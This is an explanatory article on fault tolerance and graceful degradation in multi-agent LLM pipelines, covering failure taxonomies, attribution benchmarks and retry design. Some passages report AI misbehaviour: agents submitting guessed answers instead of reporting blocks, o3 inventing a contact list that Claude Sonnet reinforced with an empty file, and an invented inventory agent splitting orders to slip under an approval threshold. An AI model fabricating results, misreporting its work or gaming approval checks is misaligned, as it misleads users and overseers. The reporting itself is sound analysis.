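# Fault tolerance and graceful degradation in multi-agent LLM pipelines

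## Agent pipelines and the vocabulary of fault tolerance

Fault tolerance is the ability of a system to keep working correctly after something inside it goes wrong. Engineers developed it over decades for hardware, networks and databases. It now matters for products built on large language models (LLMs) because many of them run as pipelines, in which one model splits up a task, passes the parts to other models and combines the results. Any of those models can crash, stall or return something false. When that happens, a well-designed pipeline delivers less, or delivers it later, without delivering anything wrong, which engineers call graceful degradation.

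### Agents, tool calls and subagents

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action and reading the result until the task is finished or something stops it. The action is usually a tool call, a short structured message that names a function, such as a database lookup, and supplies its arguments. The model only writes the message; the software around it runs the function, returns the result and keeps track of the state. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness. Either the model or the harness can fail while the other works correctly.

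People use the word "agent" in different ways. Willison, in *Building effective agents*, complains that most people who use it assume everyone else shares their definition, and praises Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic for clearly distinguishing agents from workflows. They call a system a workflow if predefined code controls the models, and an agent if the model directs its own process and tool use.

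An orchestrator, which can be an agent or an ordinary program, splits a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. A subagent receives one part and reports back. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding product Claude Code, a subagent has its own instructions, tools, permissions and context window (the text a model can take in at one time), and returns only a summary. In the transcript, the whole delegation appears as a single tool call. Returning only a summary keeps long files out of the orchestrator's context, but the orchestrator also doesn't see the evidence behind the summary. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends calling specialists as tools in this way when the main agent should stay responsible for the final answer. The alternative is a handoff, in which a specialist takes over the conversation.

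### A refund pipeline

For example, a shop might use such a pipeline to handle refund requests. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for the money back. The kettle's list price is $75, but the customer bought it on sale for $60 twelve days ago. The shop refunds damaged goods in full within 30 days.

1. The orchestrator receives the request and calls two subagents.
2. The order subagent queries the order database and reports the item, the date, the price paid and any earlier refund.
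3. The message subagent reads the customer's message and reports what the customer wants and why.
4. The policy subagent takes both reports, applies the refund policy and returns a decision: pay $60.
5. A verifier, in this case an ordinary program, compares the decision with the order database and either releases the payment or blocks it.
6. The payment subagent calls the payment service.
7. The orchestrator writes to the customer.

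Payment is the step that the shop cannot easily take back, which is why the verifier stands in front of it.

A pipeline can go wrong even when every subagent does its own job properly. Suppose the customer with the damaged kettle has since bought a toaster. The message subagent correctly reports a damaged kettle, the order subagent correctly reports the latest order, which is the toaster, and the policy subagent approves a refund for the toaster. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) make the general point that combining safe agents does not guarantee a safe system.

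### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the standard vocabulary. A failure is an event in which the service delivered to the user deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error, or what investigators judge to be the cause.

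If the order subagent in the refund pipeline takes the list price from the database instead of the price paid, that mistake is a fault. The error is the resulting $75 figure in its report, which the policy subagent then copies into its decision. The pipeline fails if the customer receives $75. If the verifier blocks the payment and the orchestrator has the order read again, the error does not lead to a failure. If the customer had paid full price, the same mistake would have produced the right number. Avižienis and colleagues call such a fault dormant.

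Whether a problem counts as an error or a failure depends on where the system boundary is drawn. When the order subagent delivers $75, it has failed as a component, but the wrong figure is still an internal error for the pipeline as a whole. Avižienis and colleagues define fault tolerance as avoiding service failures in the presence of faults, which here means keeping the subagent's failure from causing the pipeline to fail.

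Wang and colleagues apply the scheme to LLM agents and add a caution about what counts as failure. An agent that corrects its own malformed tool call has recovered from an error, but disclosing data without authority is a safety failure regardless of the agent's final answer.

### How a component can go wrong

Classical theory sorts faults by what the rest of the system can observe, because that decides which defences can work.

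| Fault | Behaviour of the component | Instance in the refund pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-stop | It halts, and the others can tell that it has halted. | The order subagent crashes and the harness returns an error code to the orchestrator. |
| Omission | It keeps running but leaves out a message or action that was due. | The payment subagent pays the customer but sends no confirmation. |
| Timing | It delivers too late or too early. | The policy subagent's decision arrives after the orchestrator has given up waiting. |
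| Byzantine | It keeps answering but may say anything, including different things to different recipients. | The order subagent reports $60 to the policy subagent and $75 to the orchestrator. |

Fail-stop faults are the easiest to handle because the rest of the system can detect them. Omission and timing faults are harder because an orchestrator that receives no message cannot tell whether the subagent crashed, the subagent is slow, or the message was lost. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reflects this in its classification of message faults, which separates a fault's origin from what the receiving agent observes. The distinction matters in the payment step, where a confirmation may be missing even though the payment succeeded. An orchestrator that treats the missing confirmation as a failure and retries will pay twice.

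Avižienis and colleagues reserve "Byzantine" for failures that different users perceive differently. Work on language models uses the word more broadly, and *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) counts both faulty and adversarial agents as Byzantine. Under this broader usage, an order subagent that invents a price and a message subagent that an attacker controls through instructions hidden in a customer's complaint are both Byzantine.

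Designers can move a component from a class of failure that is hard to handle to an easier one. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-controlled if it fails only in ways its specification allows. The verifier does this for the refund pipeline. When it catches a wrong amount, the pipeline visibly halts instead of returning a plausible false answer.

### Graceful and safe degradation

After a partial failure, a system may still offer the user some of the needed services. Avižienis and colleagues call this a degraded mode and give slow, limited and emergency service as examples. AWS's *Multi-agent orchestration* recommends an ordered list of substitutes for every critical agent, so that one agent's failure produces "reduced capability rather than workflow collapse."

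Graceful degradation means delivering a smaller or slower but still correct service when part of the system has failed. This standard is too weak for a pipeline that can spend money, because a user can mistake a correct but incomplete answer for a complete one. Safe degradation also requires the pipeline to report what is missing to the user and to take no irreversible action that it has not checked.

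Suppose the order database returns nothing for the kettle. The pipeline could respond in any of these ways:

- **It stops with a clear report.** The customer and a member of staff learn that the pipeline could not find the order and has paid nothing. Wang and colleagues call a planned stop of this kind safe termination. No money is at risk, but the customer has received no help.
- **It pays a guessed amount.** The customer mentioned "about $80", so the pipeline pays $80 and closes the case. On a dashboard that counts closed cases this looks like the best result. It is neither graceful nor safe, because nothing supports the amount and the money has gone.
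- **It answers only the part that it can check.** The message and the policy are still available. The pipeline tells the customer that the shop refunds goods that arrive damaged if the purchase is less than 30 days old, that it cannot yet confirm the order, that it has paid nothing, and that a person will look at the case. This is safe degradation.

Agents tend to guess unless something prevents it. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models chains of up to 20 dependent tasks on simulated web services, along with tools for asking a question or reporting that they were blocked. Every model failed every attempt at 18 of the chains. In those 1,710 attempts, agents asked a question or reported a block eight times. Every chain had a reference solution, so the agents were not strictly stuck, but they almost always submitted an answer despite failing.

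Ordinary code can make the same mistake. Wang and colleagues scanned the logs of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs web, file and coding agents. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator and ended the run with an explicit error code. In 25 of those 26, a fallback in the experiment script then hid the error by printing a final answer that no agent had produced.

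### The compounding formula

If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds with probability p, then

success = pⁿ

If steps fail independently, a ten-step run has a 60% chance of finishing without an error when each step is 95% reliable (0.95¹⁰ = 0.60), and a 90% chance when each step is 99% reliable (0.99¹⁰ = 0.90). Wang and colleagues calculate that at 99% per step, the chance of a flawless run falls below one half at 69 steps. A refund easily reaches ten steps when the tool calls inside each subagent are counted.

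 The two results, 0.60 at 95% per step and 0.90 at 99%, differ so much because every step multiplies the loss.

The formula assumes that steps succeed or fail independently and that a run never recovers from an error. Neither assumption holds exactly. Wan and colleagues tested independence by comparing success on whole chains with success on the same tasks attempted singly. In mid-2026, GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single tasks, which predicts a 35% success rate on chains of 20, but it passed 72.7% of those chains. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which did not re-check every intermediate task. Wan and colleagues attribute the rest to correlation, because a model that handles the early tasks in a simulated service tends to handle the later ones, so failures cluster in the same runs. Correlation raises the success rate of chains but makes redundancy less effective, since a second agent that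 goes wrong on the same orders as the first adds little protection.

The assumption of no recovery is closer to the truth for agents without outside help. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, found that agents seldom recover from their first mistake and rarely detect it. Wang and colleagues use a simple probability model with illustrative numbers to show how much recovery helps. At each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability 0.03, and a run that carries an error fails permanently with probability 0.05. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a run that carries an error returns to the clean state with probability 0.25 per step, about 60% survive with the same error rate.

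Repeating failed steps has a similar effect. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) gives the chance of success with up to r independent attempts at each step as [1 − (1 − p)ʳ]ⁿ. If each attempt has a 95% chance of success, allowing two attempts at each of ten steps raises the pipeline's chance of success from 0.60 to 0.975. Fault-tolerance mechanisms work by breaking the assumptions behind pⁿ. Retries, checkpoints and verifiers let a pipeline recover from errors, while redundant agents and alternative routes mean that no single step has to succeed.

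### Why language models strain the classical methods

The calculation for two attempts assumes that the pipeline detects each failed step. This is often a safe assumption in classical systems, where crashes and timeouts are easy to detect, but a language model usually fails by returning a well-formed wrong answer. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) injected faults into the tools of six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials without a fault, so some of the apparent detections are probably false alarms that happened to coincide with a real fault.

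The benefit of a retry depends heavily on error detection. If an agent runs ten steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and can repeat a step once when it detects an error, the chain succeeds about 94% of the time with 91.3% of errors detected and about 80% of the time with 58.8% detected. This is only an illustration, since Kraishan measured reactions to faulty tools, not to an agent's own mistakes.

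Varying output makes faults harder to detect. A classical system can run identical copies of a program and treat any disagreement as a sign of a fault. In Kraishan's experiment, though, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Two working policy subagents may word their decisions differently or reach different ones, so a mismatch alone does not show that either has failed. Variation also weakens a standard protection against double payment, in which the payment service recognises a repeated request by its key. Wang and colleagues point out that the model writes the request again on each attempt, so a key derived from the original may no longer match.

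*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the rigid protocols of conventional distributed systems with the free text that agents exchange, in which a misreading raises no exception. If the policy subagent writes "eligible once the kettle is returned" and the orchestrator passes on only "eligible", no parser will report an error. Fixed formats help, but they introduce other faults. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) analysed 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects and traced 28.0% to mismatched data formats, the largest single cause. The sample includes only problems that developers noticed and reported, so it probably overstates the share of faults that are easy to notice. A format check on the refund decision can confirm that the amount is a positive number with two decimal places, but it would accept both $60.00 and $75.00, whichever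 was correct.

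## How subagents fail and which failures go unnoticed

Subagent failures fall into five classes according to what the orchestrator receives, and the same fault can cause failures in more than one class. If the order database in the refund pipeline goes down, the order subagent may pass on the error code, wait without replying or make up a price.

| What the orchestrator sees | Instance in the refund pipeline | Does anything signal the failure? |
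|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | The order database rejects the query and the harness returns an error code. | Yes |
| Silence or delay | The policy subagent has not replied after two minutes. | Yes, if the orchestrator has a time limit |
| Malformed output | The order subagent writes "sixty dollars" where the format requires a number. | Yes, if a program checks the format |
| Well-formed wrong output | The order subagent reports the list price, $75, as the price paid. | No |
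| Correct output that another agent misuses | The order subagent correctly reports a list price of $75 and a price paid of $60, and the policy subagent refunds $75. | No |

The last two rows are silent failures because the fault produces no exception, timeout or other signal when it occurs. Microsoft describes a travel-booking agent that confirms a customer's request for a quiet hotel room but leaves the booking's special-requests field empty. The transcript looks like a success, and the customer discovers the failure at check-in. Microsoft's test suite ThinkingBox therefore checks the records an agent leaves as well as its final message. *MAESTRO* (2026), another test suite, found that wrong runs often finish without a hard error signal.

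For *MASIF* (2026), Huang, Narechania and Sinha collected 1,828 traces, which are full records of a run's messages and tool calls, and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to look for local errors that did not decide the outcome on their own. It found at least one in 54.3% of successful runs and 75.2% of failed ones. Failed tool calls, which usually produce a signal, made up 24.5% of these errors, wrong actions 23.0%, fabricated information 15.3%, faulty reasoning 8.6% and malformed output 0.2%. The count covers only cases in which the run continued, so the low figure for malformed output does not contradict the finding by Shah and colleagues that mismatched formats cause many of the faults developers report.

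Other agents rarely fixed these errors. The agent that made the error corrected it in 20.3% of cases and worked around it in 14.3%. The orchestrator stepped in for 9.8%, and another subagent made the repair in 1.4%. Another 17.6% carried over into later work unrepaired, and the rest were trivial or hard to classify. Even in successful runs, 51 of the 225 errors went unrepaired, so a correct final answer does not show that the earlier steps were sound. Most of these runs used GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, and newer models may recover more often.

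### "Nothing found" and "the search failed"

An empty result can mean that there was nothing to find or that the search failed, and a subagent that receives only the result can't tell which. Suppose the order subagent checks whether the shop has already refunded the kettle and returns an empty list to the policy subagent. If the search worked, the pipeline can pay. If the database timed out and the tool returned an empty list instead of an error, the shop may already have paid, and the pipeline would then pay a second time.

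Even people who study the log afterwards may struggle to tell whether the information was missing or the agent failed to retrieve it. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), annotators had to go through an agent's browser history and visit the websites to find out.

The order subagent should therefore return a status with every result: found, not found, or search failed. It should also return the query it ran, because a search under the wrong customer number will run without error and find nothing.

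*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends structured handoffs, in which agents fill in fixed fields instead of writing free text. In its example, a chatbot passes on an employee's travel request without a departure airport. A booking agent that receives the request as free text assumes the employee is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. If the request is a form with an empty airport field, the agent stops and asks. The empty field stops the agent because every flight needs a departure airport. An empty field for earlier refunds would need a status beside it to have the same effect, because most orders have no earlier refund.

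The same report describes a real case in which an agent did not report that it had found nothing. In AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a workspace, OpenAI's o3 invented a 93-person contact list in mid-2025 and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet found no list and created an empty file with a matching name. Every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. The four-agent team, which included o3 and Claude Sonnet, spent four days searching for the list while people repeatedly told them it was not real.

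### The MAST taxonomy

Much of the later work on these failures starts from MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025). Six experts read 150 traces from five multi-agent frameworks and named the failure patterns as they found them, rather than starting from a fixed list. Three annotators then labelled 15 traces in rounds of five, refining the definitions after each round. In the final rounds they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

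OpenAI's o1 model then applied the definitions to the full set of 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. In a test against the human labels, it reached a kappa of 0.77 and missed 23% of the failures people had marked. The taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three categories. Each category share below is the sum of the shares Cemri and colleagues give for its modes.

| Category | Failure mode | Share | Instance in the refund pipeline |
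|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Step repetition | 15.7% | The order subagent looks up the same order over and over. |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | 12.4% | The agents keep discussing the case after paying the refund. |
| | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% | The policy subagent ignores the 30-day limit. |
| | Loss of conversation history | 2.8% | The orchestrator loses the customer's first message. |
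| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% | The message subagent approves the refund itself. |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.4%) | Reasoning-action mismatch | 13.2% | The payment subagent works out that $60 is due and requests $75. |
| | Task derailment | 7.4% | The policy subagent starts drafting a new returns policy. |
| | Failure to ask for clarification | 6.8% | The customer has two orders and the message subagent picks one. |
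| | Conversation reset | 2.2% | The orchestrator starts the case again and loses its progress. |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | The policy subagent disregards a reported earlier refund. |
| | Information withholding | 0.85% | The order subagent finds an earlier refund and leaves it out of its report. |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Incorrect verification | 9.1% | The verifier compares the refund with the list price and approves $75. |
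| | No or incomplete verification | 8.2% | The verifier checks the amount but not the order number. |
| | Premature termination | 6.2% | The orchestrator closes the case before the customer has the money. |

These shares add up to 100%, so they describe the mix of failures, not how often a run fails. Some later publications, including *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), still quote category shares of 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3% from an earlier version with just over 200 traces.

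The largest failure mode in the inter-agent category, reasoning-action mismatch, can also happen to an agent working alone, because it occurs when an agent's action does not follow from its own reasoning. Without that mode, the category's share falls to about 19%.

The traces also come from old models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two small open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and CodeLlama-7B. The weakest models affect the totals considerably. For example, step repetition appeared in 196 of the 200 CodeLlama traces.

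Cemri and colleagues also tried to fix two of the systems without changing the model. One was ChatDev, which simulates a software company with agents in roles such as chief executive, programmer and tester. It originally succeeded on 8 of 32 programming tasks (25.0%). Clearer role instructions raised that to 11 (34.4%), and it reached 13 (40.6%) when the process could end only after the agent acting as chief technology officer had confirmed that the program satisfied every review. The number of tasks was small, and 19 still failed with the second change.

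The gains were smaller on AG2's MathChat, in which agents solve math problems together. With GPT-4, a prompt with a verification section raised accuracy on 200 problems from 84.75% to 89.75%. Using a separate solver, coder and verifier raised it only to 85.5%, which was not statistically significant. With GPT-4o, each change added almost five points. Cemri and colleagues conclude that better design helps but that such small fixes are not enough.

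### MAST on newer models

*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha et al., February 2026) applied MAST to 310 traces of an agent that diagnoses IT outages. Failed runs with Gemini-3-Flash contained 2.6 different failure modes on average, which makes them easier to diagnose and repair than failed runs with Kimi-K2 (4.7) or GPT-OSS-120B (5.3). Gemini-3-Flash also had by far the highest task score of the three.

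Some failure modes seem to fade as models improve. GPT-OSS-120B lost its conversation history in 24% of traces, while Gemini-3-Flash never did. Incorrect verification is more persistent. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) compared how often it occurred in failed and successful runs with the same three models:

- Gemini-3-Flash: 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones
- Kimi-K2: 83% and 43%
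- GPT-OSS-120B: 94% and 50%

Agents often declared success without properly checking. This was a much better warning sign of failure for Gemini-3-Flash than for GPT-OSS-120B, which also did so in half of its successful runs.

The design of a system also changes which failures appear. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) studied agents that can consult a stronger model and found that incorrect verification and ignored input from another agent dominated the failures. In MAST, ignored input made up only 1.9% of failures. Sebin and colleagues' results show that the failure modes still occur with newer models, but they can't be used to update the percentages for the seven original frameworks because the study covered one agent on one kind of task.

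*MAADBench* (2026) found gaps in the taxonomy and added two categories. One covers failures of a single agent's ability, such as arithmetic errors, and the other covers errors an agent inherits from an earlier step.

### Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

MAST describes what went wrong in a run. Failure attribution means finding the agent and the step that caused the failure. Zhang and colleagues define the cause as a decisive error, meaning a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ be the same run with agent i's mistake at step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. The mistake is decisive if

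Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0

If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause. In the refund pipeline, changing $75 to $60 in the order report would correct the payment, so the order subagent's misreading is decisive. The policy subagent only copied the wrong figure.

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems. An algorithm generated 126 of the systems, and the other, Magentic-One, contributed 58 logs. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the logs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels. The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the cause of each failure by reading the whole log at once, by reading it step by step, or by repeatedly choosing which half contained the error.

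Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4o was best at naming the agent at fault when it read the whole log at once, and was right 53.5% of the time. It was best at naming the faulty step when it went through the log step by step, but was right only 14.2% of the time. Random guessing, averaged the same way, would score about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step, so GPT-4o was hardly better than chance at finding the step. For the longest Magentic-One logs, with 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy fell to nearly zero.

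Results improved a lot in 2026. In August, *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reported the highest step accuracy so far on the generated systems, using Claude Opus 5 and a graph of how the agents influence one another. The table gives accuracy when the judge is not given the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Generated systems: agent | Generated systems: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
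|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once, GPT-4o (2025) | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step, GPT-4o (2025) | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Step by step, Opus 5 (2026) | 54.4% | 42.4% | 58.6% | 25.9% |
| Influence graph, Opus 5 (2026) | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

Most of the improvement in step accuracy came from the better model, which raised the plain step-by-step method's accuracy from 15.3% to 42.4% on the generated systems. On Magentic-One, the method in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) identifies the right agent more often, in 72.4% of logs, and ties for the best step accuracy. The best methods still miss the exact step in about seven of ten Magentic-One failures.

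One weakness of the benchmark is that logs from the generated systems have at most ten steps. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that a method can score well by exploiting where the labelled errors tend to fall, so it reports its attribution scores as the gain over a guess based on position. It also cites studies arguing that a single labelled step is often the wrong target, because several mistakes may have contributed to the failure.

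Who&When Pro avoids some of this uncertainty. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting one error into a successful run and kept only if that made it fail. The cause of each failure is therefore known, although natural failures are often messier. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) tests only on the multi-agent runs because attribution on the single-agent runs is nearly saturated, which suggests that much of the remaining difficulty comes from having several agents.

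### Why a pipeline needs to locate the fault

Suppose the verifier blocks a refund of $75. The policy subagent made the decision, so the orchestrator reruns it. Each retry uses the same incorrect order report and returns $75 again. Dropping the policy subagent would remove a working component while leaving the one that produced the incorrect report in place. The pipeline can recover only by rereading the order.

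Huang and colleagues measured how much correcting the right step helps. They returned failed runs to a local error and continued from either the original step or a correction written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. When MathChat answered multiple-choice exam questions, continuing from the original step rescued 1% of failed runs, while correcting it rescued 42%. On one set of mathematics problems, continuing from the original step already rescued 42%, and the correction added no clear benefit. On a harder set, the correction raised the rescue rate from 28% to 51%. Corrections made no clear difference on two sets of web research tasks. Locating the fault is therefore most useful when the same wrong input would spoil every new attempt, and even then the pipeline needs a good correction.

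An orchestrator that cannot locate the fault can restart the whole run. This repeats all the work and may repeat the payment if the payment subagent has already acted.

Knowing roughly where an error occurred is still useful. *DeFA* (2026) tested a step-by-step judge on Who&When, and it found the exact step in 27.2% of logs but came within three steps in 60.9%. A pipeline that has saved its state could go back a few steps further than the judge suggests. This may repeat some work, but restarting after the error would leave it in place.

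All these methods start from a run that is known to have failed, so a silent failure doesn't trigger a search for its cause.

### Failures that no single agent causes

Sometimes there is no faulty agent to find. In their 2025 report for the Gradient Institute, Reid and colleagues describe six ways in which a group of agents can fail:

- **Cascading reliability failures:** other agents build on one agent's error.
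- **Communication failures:** agents lose or misread information.
- **Monoculture collapse:** agents with similar models fail on the same inputs.
- **Conformity bias:** agents reinforce one another's mistakes.
- **Deficient theory of mind:** an agent wrongly judges what the others know or will do.
- **Mixed motives:** agents pursue goals that conflict.

A cascade still has a clear starting point. In one of the report's invented examples, a forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units as 105K, and other agents then buy materials, rearrange the factory and book trucks for ten times the real demand. Correcting the forecast would prevent all the later mistakes.

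In another example, the failure doesn't start with any single agent. During a power cut, an agent that manages the electricity grid reports that "Substation 7 is now stable", meaning that the substation is out of immediate danger but cannot yet carry a full load. An agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand causes a second, worse blackout. Each agent used the word as its own field does, and either could have prevented the failure by being more explicit. Blaming one of them would hide the real defect, which is that nobody had defined the word for both agents.

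Conflicting goals can have the same effect. In a third example, an inventory agent orders more stock to avoid running out, while a cash-flow agent delays orders to save money. When the cash-flow agent requires approval for orders above $10,000, the inventory agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the company loses money. The company would probably not discover the problem by testing each agent alone. It would have to change the goals to fix it, and replacing either agent with a more capable one might make the conflict worse.

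### What traces and benchmarks leave out

None of these studies gives the failure rate of a deployed system. Cemri and colleagues report that the frameworks they tested failed on 41% to 86.7% of tasks, but such rates depend heavily on the tasks. Before any fixes, ChatDev failed on 75% of the 32 programming tasks but on only about 10% of HumanEval, a standard set of short coding problems. Cemri and colleagues also had to leave out closed products such as Manus, whose full traces are not available to researchers.

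Traces also miss problems that arise when people build and maintain a system. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures from GitHub and found that 63% belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. This sample has the opposite bias, because it includes only failures that somebody noticed.

Simulations add further uncertainty because, as Reid and colleagues point out in the 2025 report, they often simplify the available tools and run too briefly to show how agents adapt to one another. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying a simulated failure rate by a safety factor that is larger for less realistic simulations, though the size of that factor is a matter of judgement.

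Rare failures are hard to rule out even with a perfect simulation. If none of n independent test runs fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 300 clean runs, the refund pipeline could still fail 1% of the time, or ten times a day for a shop that handles 1,000 requests daily. To measure silent failures, the shop would have to check a random sample of closed cases against its order and bank records.

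## Retries, timeouts and limits on runaway work

When a call to a tool or subagent fails, the orchestrator can repeat the request, change it or give up. The choice depends on the kind of error and how much time and money remain.

### Deciding whether to retry

A transient fault, such as a dropped connection or a rate limit, usually clears without any change to the request. A permanent fault, such as a missing permission, produces the same error every time. AWS's *Retry behavior* describes how the company's client libraries tell the two apart under new rules for 2026. Developers must turn these rules on until they become the default. The library checks the error code first and uses the HTTP status only if it doesn't recognise the code. For example, it retries a RequestTimeout error with status 400, even though that status normally means an invalid request.

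| What happens in the refund pipeline | Kind of fault | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The order database drops the connection. | Transient | Retry after a short wait. |
| The model provider rejects a call because the shop has reached its rate limit. | Transient | Retry after a longer wait. |
| The order subagent has no permission to read the database. | Permanent | Stop and tell a person. |
| The order number has one digit too many. | Permanent for this request | Correct the number, then send a new request. |
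| The payment service does not reply in time. | Unknown | Find out whether the customer has the money before paying again. |

The two kinds of fault can be hard to tell apart. The Amazon Builders' Library article *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* notes that data takes time to spread through a large system, so a request that fails one moment may succeed the next. If the customer ordered the kettle seconds ago, "order not found" may be a transient fault.

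Default retry rules can also misclassify errors. By default, LangGraph, LangChain's agent framework, retries failed calls from common HTTP libraries only if the status is 500 or above. Rate-limit errors usually have status 429, so LangGraph doesn't retry them, even though a short wait would often resolve them.

Once the harness has classified an error as transient, it checks that the request has attempts left, that the pipeline has budget for another attempt, and that enough time remains to wait and then complete the request. Ordinary code should make these checks. Step repetition was the most common failure mode in MAST, which suggests that a model shouldn't be relied on to count its own attempts.

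### Backoff and jitter

Retrying immediately adds load to a service that may already have too much. With exponential backoff, the maximum wait doubles after each failure until it reaches a cap:

wait = random(0, min(cap, base × 2^attempt))

Here, attempt is 0 for the first retry. AWS uses a base of 50 milliseconds for most transient errors and 1 second for rate limits, and it caps the wait at 20 seconds. After a rate limit, the first retry comes within 1 second, the second within a further 2 seconds and the third within a further 4. If the service specifies its own wait, the library uses that instead, within bounds.

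Jitter, the random part of the wait before a retry, keeps clients from retrying at the same time. Suppose 200 refund pipelines hit the same rate limit at once. If each waits exactly one second, all 200 requests arrive together and most fail again. If each instead waits a random time between zero and one second, the requests spread across the whole second. An individual pipeline may retry almost immediately, but the service receives a steadier flow of requests.

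Agent frameworks often spend a long time waiting between retries. Strands Agents makes up to six attempts when it hits rate-limit errors, waiting 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 seconds between them (*Retry Strategies*). The waits add up to 124 seconds, so an orchestrator with a two-minute limit would abandon the subagent just before its last attempt.

### How nested retries multiply

Suppose the database client tries each query three times, the order subagent calls the lookup tool three times, and the orchestrator starts the order subagent three times. If the database stays down, it receives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 queries for one refund. In general, n attempts at each of L layers can produce nᴸ calls. Amazon Builders' Library gives the example of five layers with three attempts each, which produce 243 calls, and notes that a database that began failing under load would be unlikely to recover.

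Default settings can multiply retries unintentionally. Claude Code retries transient failures up to 10 times before it shows an error, according to Anthropic. An orchestrator that starts a failing Claude Code session three times could therefore send the same model request 33 times.

Amazon's usual practice for operations that use few resources is to retry at a single layer. In an agent pipeline, the best place is usually next to the failing call, because repeating a database query takes very little work, while restarting a subagent means paying for its model calls again. The error passed to the layers above must then indicate that retrying is pointless. For example, Anthropic's Claude Code blocks new subagents when too many are already running and tells the model not to retry.

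### Retry budgets and circuit breakers

Even if each request is limited to three attempts, the load can triple when every request fails. According to AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls*, the resulting backlog can produce a metastable failure, in which the overload continues after its original cause is gone.

A retry budget limits retries across many requests. AWS gives each client a bucket of 500 tokens. A retry uses 14 tokens after most transient errors and 5 after a rate limit. The client gets those tokens back if the retry succeeds, and it gains one token for each request that succeeds the first time. When the bucket is empty, the client still sends new requests but stops retrying failed ones. In a total outage, a full bucket allows 35 retries.

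AWS says that with three attempts per request, the bucket starts to drain at a transient-error rate of about 22%. This figure matches a model in which each attempt fails independently. If the same requests fail on every attempt, each one uses 28 tokens, and the bucket drains when more than about 1 in 29 requests fail. Each client has its own bucket, so 20 subagents in separate processes would have 20 buckets unless the developer added a shared one.

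A circuit breaker goes further and stops first attempts as well. It has three states:

- **Closed:** calls go through, and the breaker counts failures.
- **Open:** after too many failures, the breaker rejects every call immediately for a set time.
- **Half-open:** when that time is up, the breaker lets a trial call through. Success closes the breaker, and failure opens it again.

For example, if ten calls to the order database fail within a minute, the circuit breaker might open for 30 seconds. During that time, the pipeline can immediately tell customers that it cannot confirm their orders, instead of making each one wait for a timeout.

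Amazon Builders' Library favors token buckets over circuit breakers because a breaker's sudden switch between states is hard to test and can lengthen recovery. For agents, a larger problem is that both mechanisms count only failures that produce a signal. If the order subagent incorrectly reports the list price for every order, the breaker stays closed and the token bucket stays full.

### Timeouts and deadlines

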